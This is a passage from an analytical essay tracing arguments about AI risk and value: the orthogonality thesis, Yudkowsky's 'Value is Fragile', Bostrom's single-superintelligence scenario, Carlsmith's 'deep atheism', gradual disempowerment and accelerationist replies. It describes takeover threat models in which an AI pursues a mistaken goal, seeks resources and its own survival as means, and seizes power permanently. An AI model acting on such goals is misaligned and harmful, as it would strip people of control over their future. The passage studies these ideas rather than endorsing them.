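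Other members were unconvinced. Peter McCluskey saw no reason for people to worry about losing some of their conflicting goals, since they already discard less important ones. Jeff Medina doubted that a mind would gain anything by losing conscious experience, and pointed out that blind people are not fitter than sighted ones. Wilson answered that human subjectivity is full of biases and mental blocks, which a more efficient design would leave out. Medina's comparison is inconclusive because blindness takes away information as well as experience.

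One reader of Bostrom's essay, Sebastian Hagen, said that he valued "whatever has objective moral relevance". Since he did not know what that was, he wanted more intelligence applied to finding out. He reasoned that if nothing was objectively relevant, his actions did not matter, so he could ignore that possibility. Yudkowsky had made almost the same argument in 1997. Bostrom's essay did not change Hagen's mind, and he added that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. Yudkowsky, who had once hoped for an objective morality, now told the list that "The problem word is 'objective'".

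The best-known convert gave reasons other than the evolutionary argument, and a person could read that argument carefully and still keep the belief it supposedly removed. But this evidence comes from a few list members and one unusually candid autobiography, so it can't establish what persuaded the whole field.

### Why intelligence needed a separate argument

Hagen's position was consistent. The evolutionary arguments apply to outcomes that nobody aims at, whereas a superintelligence would have foresight. It could notice that competition was eliminating music or consciousness and decide to stop this. Someone who accepts everything Williams wrote about langurs can still hope that a wise enough mind would see what is right and do it, and may want such a mind more urgently because natural selection is so bad.

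To undermine that hope, a critic has to show that intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to good aims. This follows from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The "almost" is needed because a very simple mind can't hold a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an agent whose only goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

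Two arguments support the thesis from different views of morality, and either is enough. In 1998, Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence would recognise what is good, but denied that recognising it guarantees the motive to pursue it. Yudkowsky came to reject the idea that pure logic could give every possible mind a motive. A reader who believes in objective moral truth can therefore accept the thesis, as long as they don't also believe that knowing this truth forces an agent to obey it.

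Some moral realists, who hold that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, argue that general intelligence includes the ability to reason about value. On this view, a machine able to reason about physics and politics would also see that suffering is bad and pleasure worth pursuing. Carlsmith points out that if minds learn moral truth through reason, aliens and AIs should come to agree with humans about morality, as people expect them to agree about mathematics. He suspects most realists would not bet on an AI becoming good through reasoning alone. Many fall back on the position that it would know the moral truth but might not care, so their realism no longer gives a reason to expect an intelligent AI to be good.

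Like the modest claim, the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. It implies that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but it does not show that the machines people build will have bad ones. A designer may succeed in giving a machine good goals, and the way engineers train a system makes some goals much more likely than others. A forecast of disaster therefore needs evidence about how machines are designed and trained, just as the strong claim needs evidence about how selection will operate.

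### What later writers took over

Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* applied both conclusions to the future as a whole. Carlsmith quotes its central claim, that any future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". The essay takes from *Thou Art Godshatter* the view that human values are many and arose by accident, and adds that leaving out a single one can ruin everything. Yudkowsky's example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks the dislike of repetition, so it replays one perfect experience until the end of time.

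The harm from leaving something valuable out of an AI's goals depends on how values combine. Suppose a good future has 20 ingredients and an AI's goals include each with an independent probability of 90%. If the ingredients contribute separately, the expected loss is a tenth of the total value. If losing any one destroys the value of all the others, the chance of a good future is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If only three ingredients are indispensable, the chance of keeping all three is about 73%. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one ingredient is indispensable, but he did not claim that all are.

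Evolution's indifference explains why nobody should expect good values to arise by luck, but it does not imply this fragility. How much value a near miss would lose depends on what is valuable. A hedonist, for example, might think that one perfect experience repeated for ever would be splendid. The essay comes close to the strong claim. An unexpected precursor is Yudkowsky's 1998 warning about a machine with too rigid a definition of "human". He had always thought values were hard to write down. He first concluded that the machine should be left to find them, and later that its designers had to make sure they got them right.

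Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) kept his 2004 scenarios but gave them a smaller role. They reappear in a chapter about a world with many competing powers, where he calls an economy without conscious beings "a Disneyland without children". Most of the book concerns a single AI that becomes powerful enough to shape the future alone. The danger there is that the AI very competently pursues the wrong goal, and this danger would exist even if selection had stopped completely. Besides orthogonality, the argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and their own survival. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would then have a reason to take what humans need.

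This changes the role of the singleton, which in the 2004 argument was mainly a possible protection against competition. In the 2014 argument, the first superintelligence might itself become the singleton and keep its mistaken goal permanently, with no rival able to stop it.

In 2024, Carlsmith combined the two lines of argument under the name "deep atheism". He defined shallow atheism as disbelief in a good God, and deep atheism as that disbelief together with a distrust of nature and intelligence. If no good mind made the world, what exists need not be good, and if reason has no moral aim of its own, an intelligent being need not be good either. He wrote that for Yudkowsky "Mind is just Nature, organized and amplified".

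Carlsmith also argues that the starting assumption behind this distrust, pessimism before looking at any evidence, depends partly on how particular one's values are. If someone shakes a box of sand, a person who values only sandcastles should expect to be disappointed, since few arrangements of sand are castles, but a person who cares only about avoiding suffering should expect to be content, because sand doesn't suffer. Carlsmith adds that evidence can quickly overturn such a starting point, and that humans have some reason to trust one another because the same conditions shaped their values.

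*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, returned to the theme of competition, arguing that humanity could permanently lose influence over its future without any single AI seizing power or any sudden jump in AI's abilities. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they have needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose that reason to look after people, and those that keep relying on slower, more expensive humans fall behind. These effects can reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and governments that no longer depend on workers' taxes have less reason to refuse.

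The mechanism is closer to Bostrom's outsourcers than to the lone machine of his book. But it doesn't require uploads or space colonisation, or depend on which minds are conscious, and it could operate over years or decades. Kulveit and colleagues dispute Continuation directly, by identifying a condition that has made economic growth good for people and describing how that condition could lapse. They argue that this could happen, but do not show that it probably will. Governments could tax machines and pay everyone an income, for example, though people would then have to keep political power after losing most of their economic power.

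### People who still trust the process

Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022 and whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible, has revived Spencer's argument from physics. Guillaume Verdon and a collaborator wrote its founding notes under pseudonyms. The notes call for following the "will of the universe" and describe a "thermodynamic bias" toward larger and smarter civilisations that capture more free energy, the energy available to do work. The idea draws on the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside source of energy may tend to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy.

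The movement therefore relies mainly on Cause, and it offers a mechanism where many believers in progress offered none. Even if the mechanism exists, it does not favor intelligence in particular, since forest fires and hurricanes also dissipate energy quickly. It also does not establish Value. The notes describe converting energy into utility, but an economy of mindless modules could use as much energy as a happy one, and thermodynamics does not distinguish between the two.

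Steve Fuller, a sociologist and philosopher who defends risk-taking, objected to Bostrom's caution on other grounds. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" and complained that "Bostrom treats risk as a threat rather than as an opportunity". Fuller thought a disaster that killed many people was much more likely than one that killed everyone. He admired Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who asked how society might benefit from preparing for the worst, and he cited the internet as something Cold War planning had helped produce.

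Fuller's argument rests on Continuation, in the form of human adaptability, and on a flexible version of Value. He observed that people come to want the world they think most likely, so a later generation may welcome changes that its ancestors would have hated. He conceded that those who did not survive the transition might disagree. His Cold War example is weak evidence because, as he said, none of the worst scenarios happened. Adaptation also requires survivors who can feel satisfied, and Bostrom's outsourcers cannot. Fuller was also wrong that Bostrom refused to consider minds outside the human body, since Bostrom's 2004 essay is largely about uploads, to which he grants full moral importance.

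Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, expects AI or enhanced humans to succeed the present human race. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no authority speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually understand intelligence, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will acquire resources and power over time. He saw the change as part of a cosmic sequence from dust to stars, planets, life, and now designed minds, and thought people should be proud of bringing it about.

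Much of Sutton's forecast could have come from Bostrom or Hanson. It includes the absence of a central authority, which Bostrom would call the lack of a singleton, and it ends with competition favouring the most capable. Sutton differs from them over value. He allowed that some outcomes would be bad, but said that people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring or as strangers. That choice affects how people feel about being replaced, but not whether the machines are conscious or enjoy anything, which is what Bostrom asked about.
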